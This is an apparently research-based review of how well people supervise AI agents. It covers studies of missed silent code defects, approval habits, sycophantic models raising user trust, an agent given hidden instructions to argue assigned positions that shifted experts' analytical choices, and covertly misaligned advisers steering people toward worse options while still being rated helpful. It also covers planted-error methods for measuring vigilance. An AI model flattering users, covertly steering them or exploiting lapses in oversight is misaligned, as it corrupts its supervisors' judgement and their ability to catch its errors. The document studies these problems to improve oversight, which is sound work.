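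The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function for each task, and participants could submit it only after it passed automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed, and in two it failed the checks and a comment explained what was wrong.

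Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the average depends as much on the choice of defects as on the people. Programming skill helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate ones 39% and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

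Neglecting to check was rarely the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, and neither would a sensible test involving a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

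| Stage reached in the silent-defect tasks | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory ones | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

In five tasks, participants produced output that showed the defect but didn't understand what it meant. Some participants in the older automation studies also overlooked evidence they had opened themselves.

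Between the rounds, participants learned how well their first three solutions had done. Afterwards they chose better checks and understood the results better, but they did not check more often. The feedback may have made them more attentive, though practice could also have helped. One participant said the results made them think there might be "a trap in the questions". A programmer at work would have less reason to suspect this.

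Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign that they had missed a defect. In 79% of cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings after the task, so finding and repairing a bug could have made them feel more thorough.

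Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of vigilance, using smart glasses that tracked participants' gaze. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it (147 against 167). But among the 16 participants who caught one defect and missed one, the rate was higher when they caught it. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish success from failure either. Successful reviews lasted longer (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and participants spent a greater share of that time not typing. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so a long review may be a result of catching an error as well as a cause.

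People seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the gap could easily shrink in a larger trial. Still, it fits the older finding that steady good performance makes people less watchful.

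The experimenters had planted these defects. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, instead chose a task that they knew the agent tended to get wrong on its own. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model with a coding agent that would predict which employees would leave. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers. The written brief pointed out that the data contained no record of who had left. Without intervention, the agent would invent that record from the same columns it then used to make predictions. This is like assuming that everyone who works long hours has quit, then using their hours to "predict" who has quit. The resulting model's apparent accuracy of about 90% is therefore meaningless.

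Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, including four whom the researchers classed as data science experts.

Ma and colleagues also rated how much of the decision-making each participant kept. People who delegated more finished more of the work but understood less of it. Personal involvement had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and +0.73 with understanding, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two designers handed in complete work but could answer none of the questions about how it was done. The time limit probably worsened the trade-off between completing the work and understanding it, since job applicants originally had several days for the same task.

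According to the abstract, participants who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but this claim has weaker support. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These groups also differed by level of understanding, not delegation. The clearer danger is that people who delegate heavily cannot tell whether the result is valid.

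After the main task, the same people reviewed a different AI-generated analysis without AI help. More than half caught most of the flaws that were stated openly in the text. For example, 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded employees who did not use the product. But nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative correlation where the numbers showed practically none. People evidently miss this kind of error even when no agent is helping them.

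Supervisors' own accounts of how closely they supervise are unreliable too. Before the session, participants rated on a five-level scale how involved they usually stay when working with AI. The 12 novices rated themselves about one level higher on average than the researchers rated them after watching them, and none rated themselves lower. Some of the gap may exist because participants were describing their usual work, while the task in the session was unfamiliar.

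### When fewer approvals mean a different method

A falling number of approvals does not necessarily mean that people are becoming less vigilant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

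Anthropic's explanation is that new users vet each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach could be a better use of limited attention. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in a day, of which eight are faults in the code and two are harmful commands. A supervisor who approves 300 actions individually gets tired and catches only one of the commands and three of the faults. On another day with the same mix of errors, the supervisor turns approvals off and spends the time testing the finished code, catching six of the faults but neither command. The catch rate rises from 40% to 60% even though approvals fall from 300 to none. The new method is still worse if the additional command it missed deleted the customer records.

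People can also check an agent's work in ways that the agent's log does not record. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers working with GitHub Copilot. Those who understood their finished work best asked the agent for fewer checks and did more of the testing themselves. An evaluator who counted only requests for checks would have ranked these developers among the less careful.

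The number of approvals may fall even if the supervisor's vigilance hasn't changed. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than under the previous default. Comparing approval counts from before and after such a change would measure the effect of the product's settings.

The evidence that experienced users remain vigilant is indirect. Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user had already got enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more partly because people who no longer see approval prompts have to interrupt to object. People who reach 750 sessions liked the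 product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. The technology news site The Decoder took the more cautious view that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that developers were moving their attention from commands to code. Developers who granted their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If attention were moving to code, the most careful code reviewers should have been the most likely to approve commands without close review. But 61% of them often did so, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

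The survey records developers' own descriptions of their habits at one moment, so it cannot show how anyone's method changed over time. Anthropic's data come from real sessions but do not show how many errors users failed to stop. To tell a better method from a loss of vigilance, an evaluator would have to know which errors the agent made and when the supervisor could still have stopped each one.

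## How an agent's advice shifts its supervisor's trust and judgement

An agent's reliability and the number of its permission requests affect how closely its supervisor watches it. Its messages can also affect the supervisor's trust and judgement, even when its error rate stays the same. Suppose two coding agents deliver the same faulty repair for a slow web page. The first tells the supervisor that their diagnosis was right and the problem is solved. The second points out that the repair assumes the database is at fault and that nobody has tested the alternative. Both agents would get the same score if it were based only on task performance, but only the second agent's message gives the supervisor a reason to look further.

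Researchers have studied whether AI advice agrees with the user, whether its wording is confident or fluent, and whether it argues for only one option. Most of the evidence on agreement and wording comes from people using chatbots, while the best evidence on one-sided advice comes from professionals working with an agent.

### Agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. In response to 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in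 the wrong. They endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts described in a set of more than 6,000 statements.

The study later appeared in *Science*. According to Stanford (2026), the models in that version endorsed users 49% more often than people did on the advice requests and Reddit posts, and again endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the models in the preprint exceeded the human rate by 47 points on the advice requests and 51 points on the Reddit posts, which average 49. Also, the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by construction, so a relative increase over it can't be calculated. On this reading, the models endorsed about 86% of the actions in the advice requests, compared with 39% for people.

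These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. On the advice requests, the median model explicitly took a side in only 885 of 3,027 cases, so the 86% does not mean that models approve of nearly nine in ten people who ask them for advice. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in different ways.

The preprint then reports two experiments on how endorsement affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The published version has more than 2,400 participants. The table shows how ratings from people who received the agreeable replies differed from those of people who received the critical ones:

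| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The rating in the first row is the closest to a supervisor's trust because it covers whether the model is capable and dependable. Participants raised it by a little under half a point on a 0 to 7 scale, although the model had shown no evidence of competence beyond agreeing with them. They also described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Participants' personality and attitudes to AI did not significantly change the effects, so an employer probably couldn't avoid the problem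 by choosing different supervisors.

Part of the gap may arise because the live experiment had no neutral condition. The researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Some participants may have rated the second model lower because it criticised them, in which case the figures overstate how much agreement adds to trust compared with an even-handed reply.

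*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) looked for related harms outside the laboratory, in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and colleagues use "disempowerment" to describe conversations that risk leaving someone with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. An automated classifier found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this risk.

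The classifier was used to estimate how a conversation might affect a person, and nobody followed the users to see whether it did. The ratings are more relevant to evaluating agents, because people in both studies rated the model more favourably in conversations that were more likely to mislead them. A firm that surveys supervisors on their satisfaction with an agent could therefore mistake a loss of judgement for good service, and a developer that trains on such approval can make its models more sycophantic.

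### Confident and fluent wording

An agent can also report a result with more confidence than the evidence supports. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as the phrase in the title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

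The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Tone seems to matter less than a stated level of certainty. In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the replies were warm and casual or machine-like. This had a modest effect on how moral participants thought the model was, but none on whether they approved of their own behavior.

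An agent's expressions of doubt help a supervisor only if they appear where the agent is more likely to be wrong. If an agent attached "I'm not sure" to every change, supervisors couldn't use the phrase to decide which change to read first, and they would presumably learn to skip it, as they learn to click through permission prompts. An evaluator comparing two versions of an agent's summaries should therefore record whether supervisors catch more errors, as well as whether they become more doubtful.

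### Arguing for one option

Many decisions in skilled work have no single correct answer, so an agent can influence its supervisor without making an error or stating anything false. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

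The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran an advisory service for its members, and the analysts had to recommend expanding or ending it. The board wanted to see productivity rise by roughly 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out, the analysts had four choices to make on the way to a recommendation:

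- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not, or to compare their levels and adjust for other differences
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. But according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to move it across the board's threshold.

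For each analyst, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account of the study, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side while remaining honest, which meant not falsifying data and changing its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

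### How a coin flip measures deference

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice, which requires a correct answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not do that because neither option was wrong. They also could not just count how often analysts agreed with the agent, since an analyst might have preferred the same option without its advice.

The coin flip separates these two possibilities. It divides the analysts at random into a group whose agent favours option A and a group whose agent favours option B, so the analysts' own preferences should be about the same in both. If more people choose A in the first group, the agent's position must have caused the difference, apart from chance. Deference *D* is the size of that difference:

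*D* = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

Suppose 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without any advice. If they all ignore the agent, 70% choose it in both groups and *D* is zero. Their choices still match the agent's position half the time on average, 70% in one group and 30% in the other. If they always follow the agent, their choices match every time and *D* is 100 points. With groups of equal size, the share of choices that match the agent's position is 50% plus half of *D*.

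Across the four analytical choices, the analysts matched the agent's position 86% of the time, so *D* was 72 points. If no analyst picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In another 14, the analysts would have chosen the agent's option anyway, and in the remaining 14 they went against it.

The study registered four estimates of the agent's influence. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agent's position had no effect:

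| Outcome | Effect of the agent's position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The 17-point effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant, but 50 people are too few to rule out a substantial one. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 35 points. The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the analytical choices that determined the estimate the analyst based it on. In an exploratory analysis, the positions assigned to the agent on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the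 more common recommendation. A rule derived from so few cases may predict new ones less well, but this result makes the small direct effect much less reassuring.

KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could in principle have influenced which outcomes they chose. This calls for caution about the two borderline estimates, but registering the plan late could hardly produce a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups.

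### Whether the analysts knew

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent's position had been fixed in advance, according to KIberblick, and those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

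These answers do not prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. A person asked to justify a statistical method will normally give reasons for the method, whoever suggested it. A good argument may have persuaded the analysts, or they may have just gone along with the agent; the paper leaves this open. Either way, an employer reading their reports would have had little idea that the agent had decided most of the analysis.

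The order of the conversation probably contributed. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and many analysts may not have had a view yet. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

*D* by itself does not show that deferring was a mistake. If two methods are equally good, accepting the agent's suggestion saves time and loses nothing. The analysts who used the agent also seem to have done sound work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports serious errors in method or code in 6% of their analyses, compared with 55% for analysts who worked without the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. But only 11 analysts worked without the agent, and 新智元 reports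 that they chose to. They may have been less skilled or less motivated, so the comparison cannot establish how much the agent improved the work.

The deference becomes more worrying when many people use the same model. When the agent wasn't assigned a position, it picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. If ten analysts at ten firms worked on this problem, their reports might agree mainly because the same agent had advised all of them. A manager would probably take that agreement as independent confirmation.

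A catch rate would not measure this influence, because there is no error to catch. An evaluation of agents used for judgement calls could add *D* as a separate entry, but it would need many participants. With fifty analysts making four choices each, chance alone would typically move *D* by about five points, or more if each analyst's choices tend to be correlated. Two agents tested this way would have to differ by about 14 points before an evaluator could be reasonably sure which one caused more deference.

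Measuring *D* also requires hidden instructions that tell the agent which side to take, and an agent instructed to advocate may argue harder than it would in ordinary use. The 72 points therefore show how far these analysts deferred to an agent with an assigned position, and the product as sold might have more or less influence.

### Reducing one-sided influence

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also propose making decision points visible during the work and having analysts state their assumptions. Organisations would decide which choices need a person's independent judgement and set aside time for those choices. Turner suggests an instruction file that requires the agent to list its choices and explain why the analyst might choose differently.

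The trial did not test these remedies, and one of its results casts doubt on asking for the user's view first. Analysts who had already taken a position changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Some had probably held their position only loosely, and a written commitment might be harder to abandon. But an agent that knows the user's view can also agree with it too readily, so asking first could replace one-sided argument with sycophancy.

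Presenting both sides seems more promising, because people seldom look for the other side themselves. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied people reviewing the work of a data-analysis agent. When asked what they would try next, participants stayed close to the agent's decisions and rarely proposed a specific alternative. The study concludes that even a valid result can mislead people who see only the path the agent chose.

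*Agentic Path Maps* measured deference by recording participants' beliefs before and after they saw the agent's analyses. It then calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who expects a programme to raise yields by 2%, sees an analysis showing 10%, and revises their estimate to 8% has moved six points of a possible eight, a weight of 0.75. This method doesn't require a known correct answer or hidden instructions to the agent. But it works only for numerical estimates, and asking people for an estimate beforehand may make them more independent than they would be at work.

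### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the coin-flip study, following the agent led to a defensible choice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an adviser promotes a worse option (*Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the 233 participants considered financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best.

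Participants rated the options before and after at least ten turns of conversation with an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral. A second had the hidden aim of maximising a score, which was highest if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option and zero if they preferred the best one. A third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight. If one person in five would otherwise prefer such an option, multiplying the odds by five raises that to more than half. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the shift, so an evaluator who searches an agent's messages only for known manipulation tactics could miss most of the effect.

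Participants' helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to whether an adviser had a hidden aim. In the financial decisions, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two advisers with a hidden aim. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called the adviser with a hidden aim but no added tactics helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral adviser. Some participants did mention, without prompting, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

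Participants reported their preferences in hypothetical decisions. The advisers also had each participant's personality profile, which few coding agents would have. The researchers deliberately gave the advisers their aim, so the experiment measures how well people resist such advice, not how often deployed models give it.

### From chatbot users to supervisors

Only the coin-flip study and *Agentic Path Maps* involved people working with agents or reviewing their output. The experiments by Cheng and Sabour and their colleagues involved people seeking advice, and Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary chatbot conversations. Even the coin-flip study tested a close collaboration of about an hour, on a subject new to the analysts. Someone who approves the work of four agents at once has less time to think of an alternative, though each agent also has less opportunity to persuade them.

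The size of the sycophancy effects probably transfers poorly to supervising agents. People who tell an AI about a quarrel with a friend want to believe they behaved well, and they often have no independent way to check. A programmer may care less about having guessed the cause of a bug correctly, and can run a test to find out. Agreement may matter more when the supervisor designed the system the agent is critiquing, or when nothing can be tested until much later.

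It is also uncertain whether more trust would make a supervisor catch fewer errors. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, people with more favourable views of AI missed more errors, but Skitka's students relied too much on an aid even though they underrated it. A sycophantic agent could therefore raise its supervisor's trust without reducing vigilance, or reduce vigilance in a way that no question about trust would detect.

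The finding that people's own reports are unreliable has better support, because it appears in both kinds of study. Advice-seekers called misleading advisers helpful, and professional analysts seldom mentioned the agent whose arguments they repeated. To learn how an agent's messages affect supervision, evaluators should therefore compare what supervisors do when the messages differ. For example, two groups could review the same faulty code, with summaries that differ only in how much they agree with the reviewer or how certain they sound. Any difference beyond chance in how many faults the groups catch would come from the wording.

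## Measuring vigilance with planted errors

To calculate what share of an agent's errors a supervisor catches, an evaluator has to know how many errors there were. In ordinary work nobody knows the total, because the errors that supervisors miss may come to light months later or not at all. Evaluators can solve this with planted errors, which are known faults put into an agent's output or requests to see whether the supervisor stops them. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that when a supervisor misses one, the firm respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence, because even a supervisor who catches 80% of errors misses one in five. The measure becomes informative when many supervisors each face several planted errors.

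### Running the trial

The most realistic errors to plant are ones the agent has made before. A firm can collect errors found after approval and reuse them in similar tasks. The set should cover several levels of severity. For a coding agent, it might include a misleading error message, a sales total that ignores refunds, and a command that deletes customer records. The evaluator should report a catch rate for each level, since a busy supervisor may sensibly let a misleading message through. A severe error can be easy or hard to see, so each level needs both obvious and subtle examples.

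Before the trial, independent reviewers with plenty of time should confirm that a supervisor could find each planted error from the material on the screen. They should also confirm that the outputs labelled as sound contain no faults. Otherwise the evaluator will record a false alarm when a supervisor spots a real bug.

The evaluator places the errors at random points in the session so supervisors can't learn a pattern. The agent's summary has to fit the altered output, or the mismatch will reveal the error. To keep an approved error from doing harm, the evaluator can run the session in a copy of the firm's system or have software block the planted changes.

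For every output, the evaluator records whether the supervisor accepted or rejected it, and why. The reason matters because a supervisor who rejects a faulty change over its formatting has not noticed the fault. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked the reasons given by language models that review other models' recommendations, and found that 98% of correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had actually violated.

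In the debriefing, the evaluator tells participants which errors were planted and asks whether they suspected any. Participants should agree beforehand to a trial that may contain planted errors, without knowing what the errors are or when they will appear. This warning probably makes everyone more watchful than at work, so the catch rate will overestimate everyday performance. A comparison between two agents is less affected, because both groups got the same warning.

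### The airport precedent

Airports have used this method for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some bags, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag's scan again without it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold.

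Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how good this measure is, using four years of records from one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. To assess reliability, they randomly split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether those who did well in one half also did well in the other. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 projected threats per screener, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score affects someone's job, required 357.

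By the last half-year, those numbers had roughly doubled, to 189 and 728. Screeners were catching more of the projected threats, and may have improved or become familiar with the images. Once nearly everyone scores above 90%, the test can no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. An evaluator who keeps reusing the same planted bugs would face the same problem and could mistake a supervisor's familiarity with the bugs for a recovery in vigilance.

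The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, so screeners' catch rates on projected threats can be compared with their catch rates on real ones. Screeners caught 79% of the real items in 1,184 covert tests. A screener whose catch rate on projected threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which for a typical screener would mean catching about 85% instead of 79%. The measure therefore has some validity, although screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items. Likewise, we shouldn't expect a supervisor who catches 90% of planted errors to catch 90% of the agent's own errors.

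Part of that gap may come from projected threats that look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned a test for the US Federal Aviation Administration to compare screeners' performance on projected and real threats. An evaluator of agents could similarly mix invented errors with the agent's own past errors and compare how often the supervisor catches each kind.

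### Why frequent planting inflates the catch rate

People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like those baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. An evaluator who planted an error in every second output could therefore measure a catch rate of 93% for a supervisor who would catch only 70% at work, where errors are rarer.

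How much this matters depends on how often the agent already makes mistakes. If a coding agent gets one change in five wrong, adding one faulty change to every 20 raises the share of faulty changes only from 20% to 24%. But if one permission request in a thousand is dangerous, adding one dangerous request to every 20 makes them about fifty times as common.

Specific kinds of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 prohibited items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

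Planted errors can also change how well people detect real errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In some blocks they added 50 extra displays, many or all of which contained a T, and told participants after each extra display whether they had been right. Participants then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, which came without feedback. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from the impression that targets were more common, so withholding feedback until the debriefing would not stop planted errors from changing detection.

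When participants had to look for two different letters, the extra displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often in those displays. If an evaluator plants mostly calculation errors, supervisors may get better at finding those but not at finding security holes. The mix of planted errors should therefore resemble the mix of the agent's real mistakes.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the rare-target effect extends beyond fast laboratory tasks. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with twenty young adults searching for tools among other objects. Those who couldn't change an answer missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed 4% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses happen because people respond too quickly, and that rarity makes no difference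 once people can correct themselves. But only ten people had the correction key, and their miss rate still more than doubled, so the experiment could easily have overlooked a smaller effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and gave a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Wandering attention is harder to fix with a correction key than hasty responses are.

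For supervisors of agents, the effect is probably strongest for permission requests, which people answer within seconds and often can't take back. It may be weaker for a ten-minute code review, where the reviewer can reconsider. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because trained radiologists also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, according to research that Becker and colleagues cite.

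An evaluator can limit the inflation by planting errors as rarely as the budget allows and by using the same rate for every agent. Even at equal rates, frequent errors might make both groups so alert that a real difference between the agents disappears. Running part of the trial at a lower rate would show how far the catch rate falls. The lowest rate is one planted error per person, as in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers.

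### Less able or less willing

Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, and a catch rate alone can't show whether a screener is sharp-eyed or just stops nearly every bag. The airport's system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected in total, and many of those bags contained forbidden liquids or broke other rules.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for this kind of problem, separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person can tell faulty work from sound work. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence of a fault the person needs before objecting. The formulas are:

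*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A supervisor with a higher *d′* is better at telling good from bad, and one with a higher *c* is more reluctant to object.

Suppose a supervisor begins the week catching 80% of faulty changes and wrongly rejecting 10% of sound ones. By Friday, the catch rate has fallen to 60%. The table shows two things that could have happened:

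| Situation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Friday, less willing to object | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Friday, less able to tell | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

If false alarms have dropped to 3%, the supervisor can still tell good work from bad as well as on Monday but now needs stronger evidence before objecting. Perhaps the agent argues back, or rejecting a change has become tedious. An easier way to reject changes might help. If false alarms have stayed at 10%, the supervisor has become worse at telling good work from bad, and may need rest, training or better information.

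In the last row, *c* also rises, although the supervisor objects to sound work just as often as before. It rises because *c* measures the supervisor's threshold from the midpoint between typical sound and typical faulty work, and that midpoint moves when the two become harder to tell apart. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw rates along with *d′* and *c*.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for using this theory to study how people oversee AI. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They point out that for unfair outputs, the evaluator must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count catches or false alarms.

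The formulas assume that the supervisor weighs every output in the same way, but a tired supervisor may check some outputs properly and approve the rest unread. If the supervisor from the example approved half of the changes unread, the catch rate would fall to 40% and the false alarm rate to 5%. The formulas would then give a *d′* of 1.39 and a *c* of 0.95, which looks like a loss of ability combined with reluctance to flag changes, even though the supervisor would be as capable as ever on the changes they read. Records of which files the supervisor opened help to distinguish these cases.

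*d′* also can't be calculated when a supervisor catches every planted error, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction, which Chen and colleagues used, adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of planted errors. Catching five out of five then counts as 92%, and twenty out of twenty as 98%, so the *d′* of someone with a perfect score depends largely on how many errors the evaluator planted. With only a few errors per person, *d′* is too imprecise for judging individuals.

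### Cheaper signals

Planting errors is laborious, and a firm may prefer to use data it already has. Mitchell and colleagues propose three signs that a supervisor's attention may be fading: shorter reviews, less frequent disagreement with the agent, and fewer requests for evidence when more is at stake. A firm could also just ask supervisors how carefully they are checking. Each of these signals has other possible causes:

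| Signal | Pattern that suggests lost vigilance | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
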